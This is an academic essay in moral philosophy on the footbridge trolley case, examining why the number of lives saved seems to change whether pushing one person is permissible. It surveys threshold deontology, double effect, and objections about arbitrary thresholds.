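# Pushing one person to save many: why the number saved changes the verdict

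## The pushing case and the verdicts to be explained

The trolley problem is a family of imaginary cases in moral philosophy about when someone may cause one death to prevent several others. In the footbridge version, a runaway trolley is heading for people who cannot get off the track, and the only way to stop it is to push a bystander off a bridge into its path. Most people say the push is wrong if it would save five. Many of them hesitate at five hundred, and many accept it at a million. The bystander's death is just as bad for the bystander at every number, so something else has to explain the shift. Perhaps saving enough lives can override the ban on killing an innocent person, or perhaps the ban is absolute and some other feature of the push depends on how many people it saves.

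### The footbridge and the switch

The standard version of the pushing case comes from Thomson's *The Trolley Problem* (1985). Someone standing on a footbridge over a trolley track sees an out-of-control trolley coming. Five workmen are on the track where it emerges from under the bridge. A very heavy weight in front of the trolley would stop it, and the only one within reach is a very large man leaning over the railing to watch. A small shove would send him over. The trolley would kill him and stop, and the five would live.

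Before the push, the large man is in no danger, and he has neither been asked for his consent nor given it. The story also stipulates that his death and the rescue of the five are both certain, though real situations are almost never so certain. People who meet the case for the first time tend to look for a way to avoid the choice. In PhilPeople's *Footbridge*, the results of a 2020 survey question for philosophers, 56 per cent opposed the push and 22 per cent favoured it. Nine of those who wrote in their own answer used the word "jump". The usual stipulation is that jumping would not help, because only the large man is heavy enough.

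In another case, a trolley is heading for five people, and a passer-by can throw a switch that turns it onto a side track, where it will kill one workman who cannot get clear in time. Thomson thought that the passer-by may throw the switch. Everyone she asked about a version in which the trolley's driver turns it said that the driver may do so. Everyone she asked about the push said that it was impermissible. In all of these cases, one person dies who would have lived, and five live who would have died.

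The steering case is the older of the two. Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from a track with five men on it to a track with one. She contrasted him with a judge who can stop a mob from killing five hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Foot's essay does include a fat man, but he is stuck in the mouth of a cave with floodwater rising behind him. Thomson's *Killing, Letting Die, and the Trolley Problem* (1976) introduced the large man on the footbridge, and her 1985 article put the passer-by at the switch alongside him. Thomson never came to think the push was more acceptable, but she did change her view of the switch. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, she argued in 2008 that it would be wrong for a bystander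 to turn the trolley.

The push makes use of its victim in a way that the switch does not, but Thomson thought this was too simple an explanation of why the two cases differ. She considered a test in which the one person vanishes just before anyone acts. The passer-by can still save the five by throwing the switch, but on the footbridge there is nothing left to stop the trolley with. The difficulty comes from a variant in which the side track loops back towards the five. There, the trolley fails to reach the five only because the one workman's body stops it, so the plan depends on him just as much as the push depends on the large man. Yet Thomson thought it was still permissible to turn the trolley.

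Her own answer was about rights. Both agents make the trolley threaten one person instead of five, but toppling a man off a footbridge infringes a right of his even if he lands unhurt, whereas moving a trolley from one track to another infringes nobody's right. She added that the right has to be a serious one. People told her that if the passer-by had to borrow the lone workman's nail file without permission to work the switch, that would be no reason to let five die. Thomson therefore accepted that the case involves matters of degree, but she discussed only how important the right is and kept the number of people saved at five. The puzzle about numbers keeps the right fixed, with the same man and the same shove each time, and changes only how many people are on the track.

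### Constraints, outcomes and intentions

Consequentialism is the view that whether an act is right depends only on its consequences. One death is a better outcome than five, so a consequentialist who considers only those deaths will treat the push as a duty, not merely permissible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) lists this verdict among the standard complaints against the theory. Some consequentialists try to avoid it by assessing general rules instead of single acts, because they think a rule against killing innocent people does more good than calculating case by case.

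A constraint is a moral ban on a kind of act that holds even when the act would have the better outcome. If there is a constraint on killing, the person on the footbridge may not push, even though five people will then die instead of one. If a murderer had sent the trolley down the track, pushing the bystander would replace five murders with one killing, but someone who accepts the constraint will normally say that the push is still wrong. Deontology is the usual name for moral theories that contain constraints.

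Absolutists go further and hold that some constraints apply whatever is at stake. An absolutist about intentionally killing the innocent thinks it is wrong whether it would save five people or a million. Someone can be an absolutist about killing but not about lying or breaking promises. An absolutist about intentional killing can also be undecided about the footbridge, because the view rules out pushing only if the push is an intentional killing. People often assume that it is, and part of the dispute about numbers is over whether they should.

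The principle of double effect, which has roots in Catholic moral theology, holds that a harm one foresees but does not intend can be permissible where the same harm, intended, would not be. Intending covers means as well as ends, so regretting a death is no defence if the plan required it. Foot illustrated the distinction by asking what happens if the victim survives. If the workman on the side track escapes by finding a foothold in the tunnel wall, the tram driver has no need to kill him. But the judge who has framed an innocent man needs him dead, and must find another way to kill him if the hanging fails.

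The footbridge is harder to classify than either. The plan clearly requires the trolley to hit the bystander, but whether it also requires his death is debatable, since his weight is what stops the trolley. The endangerment view depends on this distinction between hitting him and killing him, because it allows the push when it would save enough people but does not allow intentional killing.

Causing a death is never permissible merely because the agent didn't intend it. In its traditional form, double effect has four conditions: the act must not be wrong in itself, the agent must not intend the harm, the harm must not be the means to the good, and the good must be weighty enough to justify the harm, which is called proportionality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on double effect gives the example of a doctor who prescribes a lethal dose of morphine for kidney stones. The doctor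 may intend only to relieve the pain, but that is not a good enough reason to cause a death.

The number of people saved most obviously matters to proportionality. If the bystander's death is a side effect of the push, the push is justified only if it saves enough people, and five might be too few even if five hundred would be enough. But proportionality cannot be a matter of simple counting. One death seems proportionate to saving five when the passer-by throws the switch, so anyone who treats the death on the footbridge as a side effect has to explain why saving five is not enough there.

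Foot described a case that raises the difficulty without any pushing. Doctors can save five patients by manufacturing a certain gas, but the process will release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient whom they cannot move. The sixth patient's death does nothing to help the other five, so it is clearly a side effect, and the numbers are again five to one. Foot still thought it would be wrong to make the gas. She concluded that double effect explains rather little, and that our duty not to injure people is stricter than our duty to help them. A defender of double effect can reply that proportionality depends on more than the number of lives. That seems right to me as a description of the principle, but the defender still has to explain what else proportionality depends on.

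### Five, five hundred, a million

Foot's essay also contains an early hint that numbers matter. She wrote that we do not in general think we may kill one innocent person to rescue another, then added, without pursuing the point, that what we would do "when a great many people were involved" is a different question.

The verdict that it is wrong to push one person to save five is about as firm as verdicts on these cases get. People start to disagree when the number saved reaches five hundred, and the same person sometimes gives both verdicts. In *Probabilistic trolleys*, the philosopher Alexander Pruss (2022) first remarked that a fatal push seems wrong even to save five hundred people. A few lines later he suggested, as one way out of a puzzle, that it might be wrong to push to save five but not to save five hundred.

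For the largest numbers, philosophers usually use a different example. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on deontology, a hidden nuclear device will kill ten, or a thousand, or a million people unless someone tortures an innocent person, and many readers would consider a theory refuted if it still forbade the torture. Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues (2023) make the same point in *Beyond killing one to save five* with one killing that would save the people of a large metropolis, and their experiments found that judgments change with the number saved even when it is far smaller. A trolley cannot run over a million people, but to keep the case the same apart from the number, we can imagine that it is about to hit a bomb that would destroy a city, and that the large man's body would stop the trolley in time.

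Four kinds of theorist would judge the push as follows.

| | Saves five | Saves five hundred | Saves a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist | Required | Required | Required |
| Absolutist who counts the push as intentional killing | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Threshold deontologist | Wrong | Depends on where the threshold lies | Permissible |
| Holder of the endangerment view | Wrong | Permissible, if five hundred is enough | Permissible |

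A threshold deontologist believes in constraints but thinks they give way once enough is at stake. On the endangerment view, intentionally killing an innocent person is never permissible, but putting someone in lethal danger can be if it saves enough others. The two views can give the same verdict on the push at every number, so the pushing case alone cannot decide between them. They differ in Foot's case of the judge. If the mob holds a million hostages, the threshold deontologist will let the judge execute the innocent man, but the holder of the endangerment view will still refuse, because the judge's plan requires the man's death.

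### Three ways to respond

The simplest response is to deny that the right verdict changes at all, as both consequentialists and strict absolutists do. The consequentialist has to explain away the conviction that pushing for five is wrong, perhaps as the product of a rule that serves us well in ordinary life. The absolutist has to explain away the sense that pushing to save a million is justified. One option is to say that people confuse judging the act with judging the person, and that someone who pushed to save a city would do wrong but deserve admiration rather than blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry objects that it is odd for a morality to condemn an act and praise the person who knowingly does it, and that such a morality gives little guidance to anyone who has to choose. That objection has some force, but people do sometimes excuse a wrong act by someone in a terrible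 position, and the absolutist may only need to claim that the person is excused, which is weaker than claiming they deserve praise.

Threshold deontologists accept both convictions. They hold that pushing one person to save five is wrong because of the constraint on killing, and that pushing one to save a million is permissible because the constraint is overridden. This is the most direct reading of the pattern, but it means accepting that there is some number at which one may deliberately kill an innocent person. That consequence also extends to the cases of the judge and the torturer.

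One can also accept the shift and keep the ban on intentional killing without exceptions, by arguing that the ban never covered the push. The push would then be wrong for some other reason when it saves only five, and that reason could weaken as the number saved rises. The endangerment view and the owed-sacrifice view both work this way. On the owed-sacrifice view, the push becomes permissible when the bystander would have a duty to accept it. Pruss, who raised that possibility in 2023, had the intuition that a person must jump in front of a trolley heading for a hundred people, but perhaps not one heading for five.

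## Threshold deontology: a ban on killing that gives way when enough lives are at stake

Threshold deontologists, also called moderate deontologists, think the constraint on killing is real but gives way once enough lives are at stake. They disagree about how many lives that takes and whether the number of people saved is the right thing to count.

### The argument from the two verdicts

The argument starts from two verdicts that many people share: pushing the bystander to save five is wrong, even though fewer people would die, but pushing him to save a million is not. The first verdict implies that there is a constraint against pushing him. The same constraint applies in the second case, because the agent does the same thing to the same man. So a constraint can apply to an act that is still permissible, which absolutists deny.

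Someone who holds the endangerment view or the owed-sacrifice view can accept both verdicts and still resist the conclusion by denying that the ban on intentional killing is what makes it wrong to push one person to save five.

Threshold deontologists can answer with a case in which the killing is harder to describe as anything else. In *How Deontologists Can Be Moderate (and Why They Should Be)*, Johnson (2019) imagines nuclear devices that will kill everyone from Washington to Boston. An agent, Janik, can stop them only by reaching a detonator inside an innocent bystander, which will kill the bystander. Meanwhile, a surgeon, Leona, could save five patients by killing a healthy one for his organs. Johnson expects us to think that Janik may kill and Leona may not. She also says that Janik intends the killing, but this is debatable by the test Foot applied to the judge, because Janik's plan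 would still work if the bystander somehow survived.

A hijacking case from the philosopher Anthony Ellis, described in Cook's *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology* (2017), avoids this problem. Terrorists will blow up a plane with 400 people on board unless someone commits a murder, and only a death will satisfy them. Anyone who thinks the murder is permissible, whether it saves 400 people or a million, has accepted an exception to the ban on intentional killing itself. But some people who would push the man off the bridge to save a million may balk at murdering on a terrorist's orders, and the case doesn't strengthen the argument for them.

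### Who holds the view

Robert Nozick raised but did not settle the question of whether constraints still hold when respecting them would lead to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on deontology calls "moral catastrophes" (*Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, 1974).

Michael Moore's *Torture and the Balance of Evils* (1989) responded to the report of the Landau Commission, an Israeli inquiry that had found the methods the country's General Security Service used to interrogate terrorist suspects largely defensible. According to Larry Alexander's *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000), a critique of threshold deontology, Moore holds that one may not kill or torture an innocent person to save two or three others from death or torture, but that if the number is large enough, the act becomes permissible or even mandatory. He also gives more weight to preventing something horrible than to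 making people who are already comfortable better off.

In a passage that Cook quotes, Moore says almost no decision a real interrogator faces will reach the threshold, and that below it the ban on torturing the innocent works just as an absolutist's ban would. He compares the threshold to a dam, an image he credits to Joseph Raz. Water can rise a long way behind the dam without affecting the other side, until it spills over.

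Other philosophers state the view in terms of rights. In *The Realm of Rights* (1990), Thomson says that we infringe a right whenever we act against it, and violate it only when we do so impermissibly. Johnson applies the same distinction to constraints. For an absolutist every infringement is a violation, whereas a threshold deontologist thinks that some infringements are permissible. Samantha Brennan's *Thresholds for Rights* (1995) adds that more must be at stake to justify infringing a more serious right, so much less would justify punching someone on the nose than killing them. The Stanford entry calls this a sliding scale, and contrasts it with a simpler version on which every constraint gives way at the same level of disaster. That version is hard to believe, since it implies that justifying a lie would take as great a disaster as justifying a killing.

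Shelly Kagan's *Normative Ethics* (1998) classifies theories in a way that covers all of these positions. It counts anyone who accepts at least some constraints as a deontologist, and calls deontologists moderate if they think constraints can give way, though not everyone accepts this classification.

### What the threshold measures

In the pushing case only one person is killed, so a threshold of at least a hundred people saved is equivalent to a threshold of at least a hundred saved for each person killed. The two thresholds differ when more than one person would be killed.

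The simplest threshold is a fixed number of people saved. Thomas Nagel used fifty as an illustration of the number needed to justify killing one innocent person. If fifty were enough however many people the agent killed, it would be permissible to kill forty-nine people to save fifty, so the threshold needs to account for the number killed. A difference threshold sets a minimum for the number saved minus the number killed, and a ratio threshold sets a minimum for the number saved divided by the number killed.

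Suppose one agent can save 60 people by killing 1, and another can save 120 by killing 10. If the threshold is a difference of 100 between the number saved and the number killed, only the second agent may kill, because the differences are 59 and 110. If the threshold is a ratio of 50 saved for each person killed, only the first agent may kill, because the ratios are 60 and 12.

| | Difference | Ratio | Difference threshold of 100 | Ratio threshold of 50 |
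|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killing 1 to save 60 | 59 | 60 | Wrong | Permissible |
| Killing 10 to save 120 | 110 | 12 | Permissible | Wrong |

The two thresholds give opposite verdicts, although both require a killing to save many more lives than it takes. The ratio seems closer to what most deontologists want. If each victim has a right not to be killed, each extra victim should add substantially to the number of people the act must save. Under a difference threshold, an extra victim adds only one. An agent could kill a thousand people to save eleven hundred, which few people who believe in constraints would accept. There is also some experimental evidence that people's judgments follow the ratio rather than the difference.

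A difference threshold also has an odd effect on pairs of acts. Suppose the threshold is 100. Killing 1 to save 60 gives a difference of 59, which falls short, but two such killings together kill 2 and save 120, a difference of 118. Each killing would be wrong by itself, yet a plan to do both would meet the threshold. A ratio threshold would treat the single killing and the pair alike, because the ratio of saved to killed is 60 in both cases.

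The legal scholars Eyal Zamir and Barak Medina have tried to make such thresholds exact enough for economists to use. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis approves of any act whose benefits exceed its costs. Zamir and Medina's *Law, Economics, and Morality* (2010) proposes adding constraints to the analysis by means of mathematical threshold functions, which determine whether an act that infringes a constraint is permissible. If we consider only lives, a very simple function of this kind would make killing *k* people to save *s* people permissible only if

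*s* ≥ *a* + *bk*

Here *a* is the fixed number of lives that any killing has to save, and *b* is the number of additional lives it has to save for each victim. The difference threshold in the table has *a* = 100 and *b* = 1. The ratio threshold has *a* = 0 and *b* = 50. A threshold set at a fixed number of people saved has *b* = 0, so the number required stays the same however many victims there are.

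Wonnell (2011), in *Deontology, Thresholds, and Efficiency*, doubts that any straight-line function could match our judgments. We might think it permissible to kill ten innocent people only to save ten thousand, a ratio of 1,000 to 1. Yet we might also think it right to use an atomic bomb that kills ten million innocent people to save the human race of seven billion, a ratio of only 700 to 1.

That example counts against a pure ratio, but a straight line with a fixed part is consistent with it. If *a* is 5,000 and *b* is 500, then killing ten people requires saving exactly 10,000, and killing ten million requires saving about five billion. But this line requires saving 5,500 people to justify killing one and only 500 more to justify killing a second, and it is hard to see why the second death should need so much less. The example also changes more than the numbers, since the ten million would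 presumably have died anyway along with everyone else, and many people think that human extinction would be worse than the deaths alone.

Wonnell has other doubts that do not depend on the shape of the function. One is that someone who follows a moral rule is not supposed to be constantly doing sums. Another is that a function with so many adjustable parts is open to political abuse, because officials can choose which acts count as infringing a constraint and how much it takes to override one.

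A function also needs a rule about which benefits count. The Stanford entry mentions the case of killing one person to prevent a million headaches. If headaches count even slightly towards the threshold, enough of them will justify the killing, so someone who finds that absurd has to exclude small benefits altogether. Johnson also excludes some larger things, because she counts only effects on people and, to some extent, animals. It might therefore be wrong to break someone's little finger to save a species of tree, unless losing the species would harm enough people or animals.

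### Thresholds and weighing

This arithmetic can make threshold deontology look like the much older idea of weighing duties against each other. W. D. Ross argued in the 1930s that our basic duties are only prima facie duties, meaning that each can give way to a weightier one. On this model, the person on the footbridge has a duty not to kill and a duty to help. Each extra life at stake adds weight to the duty to help, until it outweighs the duty not to kill. If the duty not to kill is heavy enough, the weighing model can give the same verdicts as a threshold model for any number of lives from five to a million.

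According to the Stanford entry, threshold deontology differs from Ross's view in practice because threshold deontologists usually set the threshold so high that their verdicts are closer to an absolutist's than Ross's would be. But we still weigh a very heavy duty against other considerations, so height alone does not make a threshold different in kind from a heavy duty.

There is a structural difference if the constraint prevents lesser reasons from being weighed against it at all. Raz described norms that both give a reason of their own and deprive certain other reasons of their usual force. On the footbridge, the five lives would be excluded from the weighing rather than outweighed. Cook uses Moore's dam analogy to make a similar point. Consequences always count towards the threshold, but until they pass it, letting them happen is not wrong in any respect.

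If the threshold is fifty lives, Cook's view implies that someone who refuses to push and lets forty-nine people die has done nothing even slightly wrong. Ross's view is that the refusal may be right, but the forty-nine had a real claim to help that went unmet. Ross's view seems closer to how most people would feel. It is hard to believe that forty-nine deaths have no moral weight against the constraint when fifty are enough to defeat it.

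Johnson argues against simple weighing by appealing to moral residue. If human welfare and human dignity were two values on the same scale, she argues, whichever lost should leave the same kind of residue, so someone who refused to murder one person to save two would have to feel something close to remorse about the two. Johnson rightly finds that suspect, but it is much less suspect when the refusal lets nine hundred people die and the threshold is a thousand. She herself allows that an absolutist who lets 10,001 people die may fittingly feel a kind of remorse about them.

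Moore's later defence accepts more of the weighing model. In *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018), a chapter in a volume edited by Heidi Hurd, he argues that the more stringent obligation takes precedence both below and above the threshold. The threshold is the point at which the obligation to prevent the disaster becomes more stringent than the obligation not to kill. This is meant to answer Alexander's complaint that thresholds are arbitrary additions to deontology, since a single principle explains why the constraint holds when five lives are at stake but gives way when a million are. But it also makes the view much harder to distinguish from Ross's, unless stringency is something other than weight.

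The sliding-scale version may also be close to consequentialism. The Stanford entry, citing the economist Amartya Sen, suggests that it may give the same verdicts as a consequentialism that gives more weight to what an agent does than to what the agent allows. For example, if an agent must count a killing he commits as fifty times worse than a death he fails to prevent, he should kill one person only to save more than fifty. A threshold deontologist can accept that the verdicts match and still disagree about why a killing is wrong. The consequentialist thinks it is wrong because it makes the outcome worse from the agent's point of view, and the deontologist because of what it does to the victim.

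### Whether one must push, and whether it still wrongs the victim

Once the number of lives at stake passes the threshold, the push may be merely permissible or a duty. Moore, in Alexander's summary, says one is "permitted, and perhaps required" to act. Johnson thinks the push is a duty.

Cook proposes that the verdict changes twice. In the hijacking case, he supposes for illustration that the murder is wrong if it would save fewer than fifty people, optional if between fifty and a hundred, and required beyond that. His evidence is that our intuitions become fuzzy in the middle of the range. He thinks this is because the ban on killing and the lives at stake weigh about the same there, so we would not blame someone for choosing either way.

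The proposal that pushing is optional within some range of numbers is attractive, but unclear intuitions are poor evidence for it. Someone who hesitates over pushing one person to save five hundred may think that both choices are permissible, or may think that only one is and not know which. A better argument starts from a point in the Stanford entry, that thresholds can apply to our permissions as well as to our constraints. Morality ordinarily permits people to refuse very large sacrifices for strangers, and having to kill a man with one's own hands is a heavy burden. So the constraint against killing might give way at one number and the permission to refuse might end only at a higher one, which would make the push optional between the two.

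It is harder to say whether the push still wrongs the bystander. Alexander objects that threshold deontologists treat people as protected until the threshold and then as resources for others to use. If the constraint simply lapsed at a million lives, the bystander would have no complaint about being pushed.

Cook replies that the constraint never lapses. He thinks pushing a man to his death is always wrong in one respect, even when it is the right thing to do overall, so it makes sense for the person who pushed to feel regret or try to make amends. Johnson agrees that the constraint still applies, but she does not call the permissible killing wrong at all. She argues for her view by comparing two people who each save a net 10,000 lives. Claudia, a rich entrepreneur, gives a charity a million dollars that she will hardly miss. Janik kills an innocent person to stop a bomb that would kill 10,001.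 We admire Claudia if she acts gladly and feels proud afterwards, but something is badly wrong with Janik if he does the same.

Johnson thinks Janik should feel "tragic-remorse", a term from the philosopher Stephen de Wijze for the guilt and anguish of someone who has knowingly done a terrible thing that morality required. Regret is too weak, because any onlooker could regret the death. Bernard Williams described the special regret of a lorry driver who has run over a child through no fault of his own, but Janik kills by choice. Ordinary remorse implies that he should have done something else. In Johnson's view, someone who kills in such a case without feeling tragic-remorse has done the right act but has failed to respect the victim fully.

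This is a convincing account of how a decent person would react, but it is weaker evidence about what the victim is owed. A consequentialist can also hope that people will be horrified by killing, since people who aren't are dangerous. Johnson admits that consequentialists might be able to account for the same results, and she bases the rest of her case on the value behind the constraint.

The constraint would have a more practical role if it still guided the choice past the threshold. Suppose two bystanders are on the bridge. Pushing one will save a thousand people, and pushing both will save 1,002. If the threshold is a thousand and only outcomes matter beyond it, the agent should push both, because that leaves one more person alive overall. But the second man then dies to save two, which is the kind of killing the constraint was meant to rule out. The Stanford entry notes that it is unclear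 how threshold deontologists should reason past the threshold. To protect the second man, they have to say that the constraint still applies to each victim and that each killing needs its own justification.

### Is it still a deontology?

Saul Smilansky's *Can Deontologists Be Moderate?* (2003) argues that they cannot. In the passages that Cook quotes, Smilansky objects to Kagan calling people deontologists just because they accept some constraints. If punishing an innocent person is the only way to stop terrorists from destroying a city, Smilansky says, it may be right to do it, but nobody can do it *as a deontologist*, because punishing the innocent is a paradigm of injustice. He describes following constraints up to a point and consequences after that as a "half-and-half" position, and says we should call someone who holds it a pluralist. He thinks the label matters because the word "deontology"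 hides how many different kinds of concern ordinary morality contains.

Cook answered this in the thesis and then in a 2018 article, *Deontologists Can Be Moderate*. The thesis argues that the mixture is nowhere near half and half. If it takes fifty lives to justify killing one person, the constraint will settle almost every real decision, and the threshold deontologist will agree with the absolutist. Constraints also come first in the theory, because we have to know how serious a constraint is before we can say what would override it. And breaking a constraint remains wrong in some respect even past the threshold.

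Cook concedes that a theory with low thresholds would not be a deontology. If trivial benefits could override its only constraint, it would effectively be consequentialism. That seems right, but it weakens his reply, because it makes being a deontologist a matter of degree. A pluralist can also think that one value matters fifty times as much as another, so showing that constraints are very weighty does not show that there is only one basic kind of moral concern.

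Johnson tries to show this. She argues that respect for people's dignity explains both the constraint and its threshold. Respect rules out killing the bystander, but it also requires us to acknowledge everyone else whose life depends on what we do. She says an absolutist can't really acknowledge them. Once the absolutist sees that saving the 10,001 would mean killing someone, those 10,001 lives can't change the decision, and there is something insincere about claiming to take them into account. We properly acknowledge a person only if there is some situation in which that person would change our decision.

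An absolutist can fairly reply that the 10,001 do make a difference in many situations. If the absolutist could save them by pulling a lever or giving up a fortune, their lives would be reason enough to do it. Johnson needs the stronger claim that they must be able to make a difference even when saving them requires killing an innocent person, which is the point in dispute.

Johnson also has to explain why saving five people is not enough to justify killing one. She argues that harming someone is much more disrespectful than failing to prevent harm, so a great deal must be at stake before killing becomes an option. She adds Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's idea that people have a status that makes it wrong to ignore them, as well as one that makes it wrong to harm them. Compared with absolutism, a threshold gives the man on the bridge less protection from harm but gives the people on the track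 a stronger claim not to be ignored. Johnson says that how to balance the two still needs working out. She does not expect the theory to tell us where the threshold lies, and relies on our judgments about cases to locate it.

If her argument works, Smilansky is wrong to say that the threshold must come from a separate, consequentialist concern. The million people on the track would matter for the same reason as the man on the bridge, because each is a person with dignity. But the threshold deontologist would still have to compare what we owe the man with what we owe the million, and Smilansky had that comparison in mind when he called the view pluralist.

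## Objections to a threshold: where it lies and what happens near it

If pushing the man off the bridge is wrong when it saves five people but permissible when it saves a thousand, then at some number in between, one more person on the track makes it permissible. Alexander, quoted by Cook, asks whether the threshold for killing is 2 lives, 20, 200 or 2,000, "and why?" He also describes cases in which a threshold gives strange results when the number of people at risk is close to it.

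### Why a thousand and not 999?

Ellis's paper on the problem, *Deontology and the Arbitrary* (1992), is the source of the hijacking case. Ellis numbers the possible murders from Act 1, which would save one person, to Act 400, which would save everyone on the plane. A threshold deontologist thinks that Act 1 is wrong and Act 400 is not. According to Ellis, this seems to commit them to four claims:

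1. There is a number of lives at which the murder stops being wrong.
2. Any choice of that number is arbitrary.
3. That number marks the difference between wrong and right.
4. The difference between wrong and right cannot be arbitrary.

These can't all be true, because if an arbitrary number marks the difference between wrong and right, the difference is arbitrary too. Ellis takes the third claim to be undeniable, so threshold deontologists have to reject one of the others or accept a contradiction. He doesn't think they can accept one, since cases like the hijacking really happen and no one can use an inconsistent theory to decide what to do about them.

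People who call the threshold arbitrary may mean that nobody knows the number, that there is no exact number, or that the theory doesn't explain why the number is what it is.

Not knowing the number is the least serious of these problems. Someone who can't tell whether the threshold is 400 or 4,000 still knows what to do about five people or a million. But Ellis doubts that an exact threshold exists. He contrasts it with the belief that a foetus becomes a person at an exact moment we cannot identify, perhaps because God makes it a person then. He thinks this belief is false but sensible, because there could be facts about persons that we don't understand. Suppose instead that the murder becomes permissible at Act 27. We already know how twenty-seven deaths compare with twenty-six, and it is hard to imagine what else we could discover that would show the threshold falls between them.

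### The vagueness reply

Many threshold deontologists reject the first claim and say there is no exact number. No single hair makes the difference between being bald and not, yet some people are clearly bald and others clearly aren't. Similarly, pushing one person to save five could be clearly wrong and pushing one to save a million clearly permissible, with no sharp line between them.

In support of this reply, Ellis grants that wrongness comes in degrees and that we can always find a case between two others. For example, murdering someone to save 56 people and the manuscript of a good novel falls between murdering someone to save 56 people and murdering someone to save 57. The change from wrong to right could then be as gradual as the change from red to orange. But he says this doesn't remove the arbitrariness. If the change happens gradually somewhere between 50 and 60, we can still ask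 why it doesn't happen between 7 and 20. Agreement about which shades to call red settles where red ends, but agreement can't settle a moral question, because a person has to be able to conclude that their whole society is mistaken.

A similar dispute concerns moral status, which is whether and how much a being counts morally for its own sake. Many theories give a being full moral status if it has enough of some capacity, such as autonomy, and critics ask why slightly less would not be enough. Floris and Timmer (2025), in *Arbitrariness and the Threshold for Moral Status*, call a threshold arbitrary if we lack sufficient justification for putting it at one level rather than another. They call it vague if, at some levels of the capacity, it is indeterminate whether a being qualifies, however much we know about the being.

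They argue that vagueness doesn't remove arbitrariness. A vague range must end somewhere, or it would cover the whole scale, and we can still ask why it ends where it does. They also think we should tolerate vagueness only when little depends on it. The vagueness of "dark" does no harm when we tell a child to play outside until dark, but a great deal depends on whether a being has full moral status.

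The argument about where the range ends is weaker than it looks. The borderline cases of baldness have no sharp beginning, but they don't include people with thick hair. A threshold deontologist can say that the borderline cases of permissible killing are limited in the same way, so vagueness does answer the complaint about 999 and 1,000. It doesn't explain why those cases lie around a thousand rather than around ten, which was Ellis's point about ranges.

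### What could explain the number

Ellis thinks nothing could explain where the threshold lies, because the considerations on each side are of different kinds. For a deontologist, murder is wrong in itself, not because of its results, whereas the reason to save the passengers is a reason to bring about a result. He contrasts this with breaking the speed limit on an empty road to get someone with a heart attack to hospital. We know roughly how to assess that excuse, because speed limits exist to prevent death and injury and the driver is trying to save a life. The ban on murder, as deontologists understand it, has no aim that would let us compare it with the passengers' lives. Ellis also doesn't think it helps to say that a wise person can judge the matter without a formula. Judgement needs some basis, and he calls the appeal to it "little more than bluff and rhetoric".

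If this argument works, it also applies to promises. Most people would break a promise to meet a friend for lunch in order to take an injured stranger to hospital, but not to help the stranger look for a lost umbrella. The duty to keep a promise doesn't exist to reduce injuries, and nobody can say exactly how bad an injury has to be to justify breaking one. Ellis could accept that promises raise the same problem, but he would then be objecting to nearly all ordinary moral weighing, not just to thresholds for killing.

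Moore's appeal to stringency, in the chapter in Hurd's volume, is a partial answer. If the obligation to rescue becomes more stringent with each additional person at risk, nobody has to add a threshold to the theory, just as nobody has to add a tipping point to a scale when putting weights on one side.

This explains why there is a threshold but not where it is. To locate it, we would need to know how stringent each obligation is, and according to the chapter's summary, the account of stringency must not beg the question. If our only evidence that the ban on killing is as stringent as the duty to save a thousand people is that we would allow killing one person to save a thousand, then stringency doesn't explain why the threshold is a thousand. An independent test might be how much people must give up to comply with each duty. If someone must lose a leg rather than kill one person, but must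 lose a leg to save strangers only when there are at least a thousand of them, the two duties would seem about equally stringent at that number. But people are unlikely to have firmer views about when someone must sacrifice a leg than about trolley cases, so this test may only move the uncertainty.

### Cook's appeal to shared intuitions

Cook agrees with Ellis that there is no principled way to weigh the two kinds of consideration, but denies that this makes the threshold arbitrary. He thinks threshold deontology is supposed to put common-sense morality in order, so we can use common-sense judgments to locate the thresholds. He suggests finding the number at which people, on average, begin to be unsure whether the murder is wrong, and the number at which they become sure that it is required. Those numbers would mark the two ends of his optional range. They might differ between cultures and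 could change as people reflect and argue.

Alexander said, in a passage Cook quotes, that even if almost everyone's intuition favoured a threshold of 56, he would want a deeper explanation of why the intuition should decide the matter. Ellis thought that universal agreement on fifty, with no reason for it, would be "an utterly bizarre mystery" from which we could learn nothing about moral theory. Cook replies that we could learn a great deal from it, because people's intuitions are the content of morality and a theory of common-sense morality can take them for granted.

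The reply is plausible if intuitions are evidence of where the threshold is. We often trust judgments that we can't fully explain, and average judgments may be more reliable than one person's. But intuitions would then only help us find the number, whereas Alexander asked what makes it the right one. Cook goes further, saying that the group's values determine the threshold. Suppose a society's average threshold falls from a hundred to sixty over a few years. Pushing a man to save eighty people would change from wrong to permissible, though nothing had changed about the man or the eighty. He could reasonably ask why he should lose his protection because other people's opinions changed. Cook also leaves absolutists and consequentialists out of the average because their intuitions are contrary to common sense, so it is less surprising that the remaining people support a threshold.

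Ellis also appeals to collective decisions, but he gives up the idea that murder is wrong in itself. A legislature that had to set a number for hijackings would use the purpose of the law to settle a rough range and then pick a point within it, as legislatures do with many other limits. Nobody would complain that the exact point was arbitrary. Ellis suggests thinking of moral requirements as having the same source and aims as the law. There could then be reasons for the range, but a deontologist would lose the kind of constraint that the threshold was meant to preserve.

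### Making less depend on the line

Ebert (2018), in *Mental-Threshold Egalitarianism*, objects to thresholds for moral status partly because they make a large moral difference depend on an insignificant factual one. Much of what seems wrong with a threshold for killing is the same, since one extra person on the track is a small change but seems to turn a murder into a duty.

Floris and Timmer accept that thresholds for moral status are arbitrary and conclude that less should depend on them. In their example, a being needs a capacity to degree 5 to have higher status. Many theories would give a being at degree 6 far more status than one at degree 4. Floris and Timmer think the difference in status between those two should be moderate, and that any large difference should come from how far apart two beings are in the capacity rather than from which side of the threshold they are on.

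The same idea applies to the push. If the threshold is a thousand lives, pushing the man would be only slightly wrong if it saved 999 people and very wrong if it saved five. Refusing to push would be slightly wrong if 1,001 people could be saved and terribly wrong if a million could. Moore's account of stringency supports this, because the two obligations are almost equally stringent near the threshold, so violating the stronger one is not much worse than violating the weaker.

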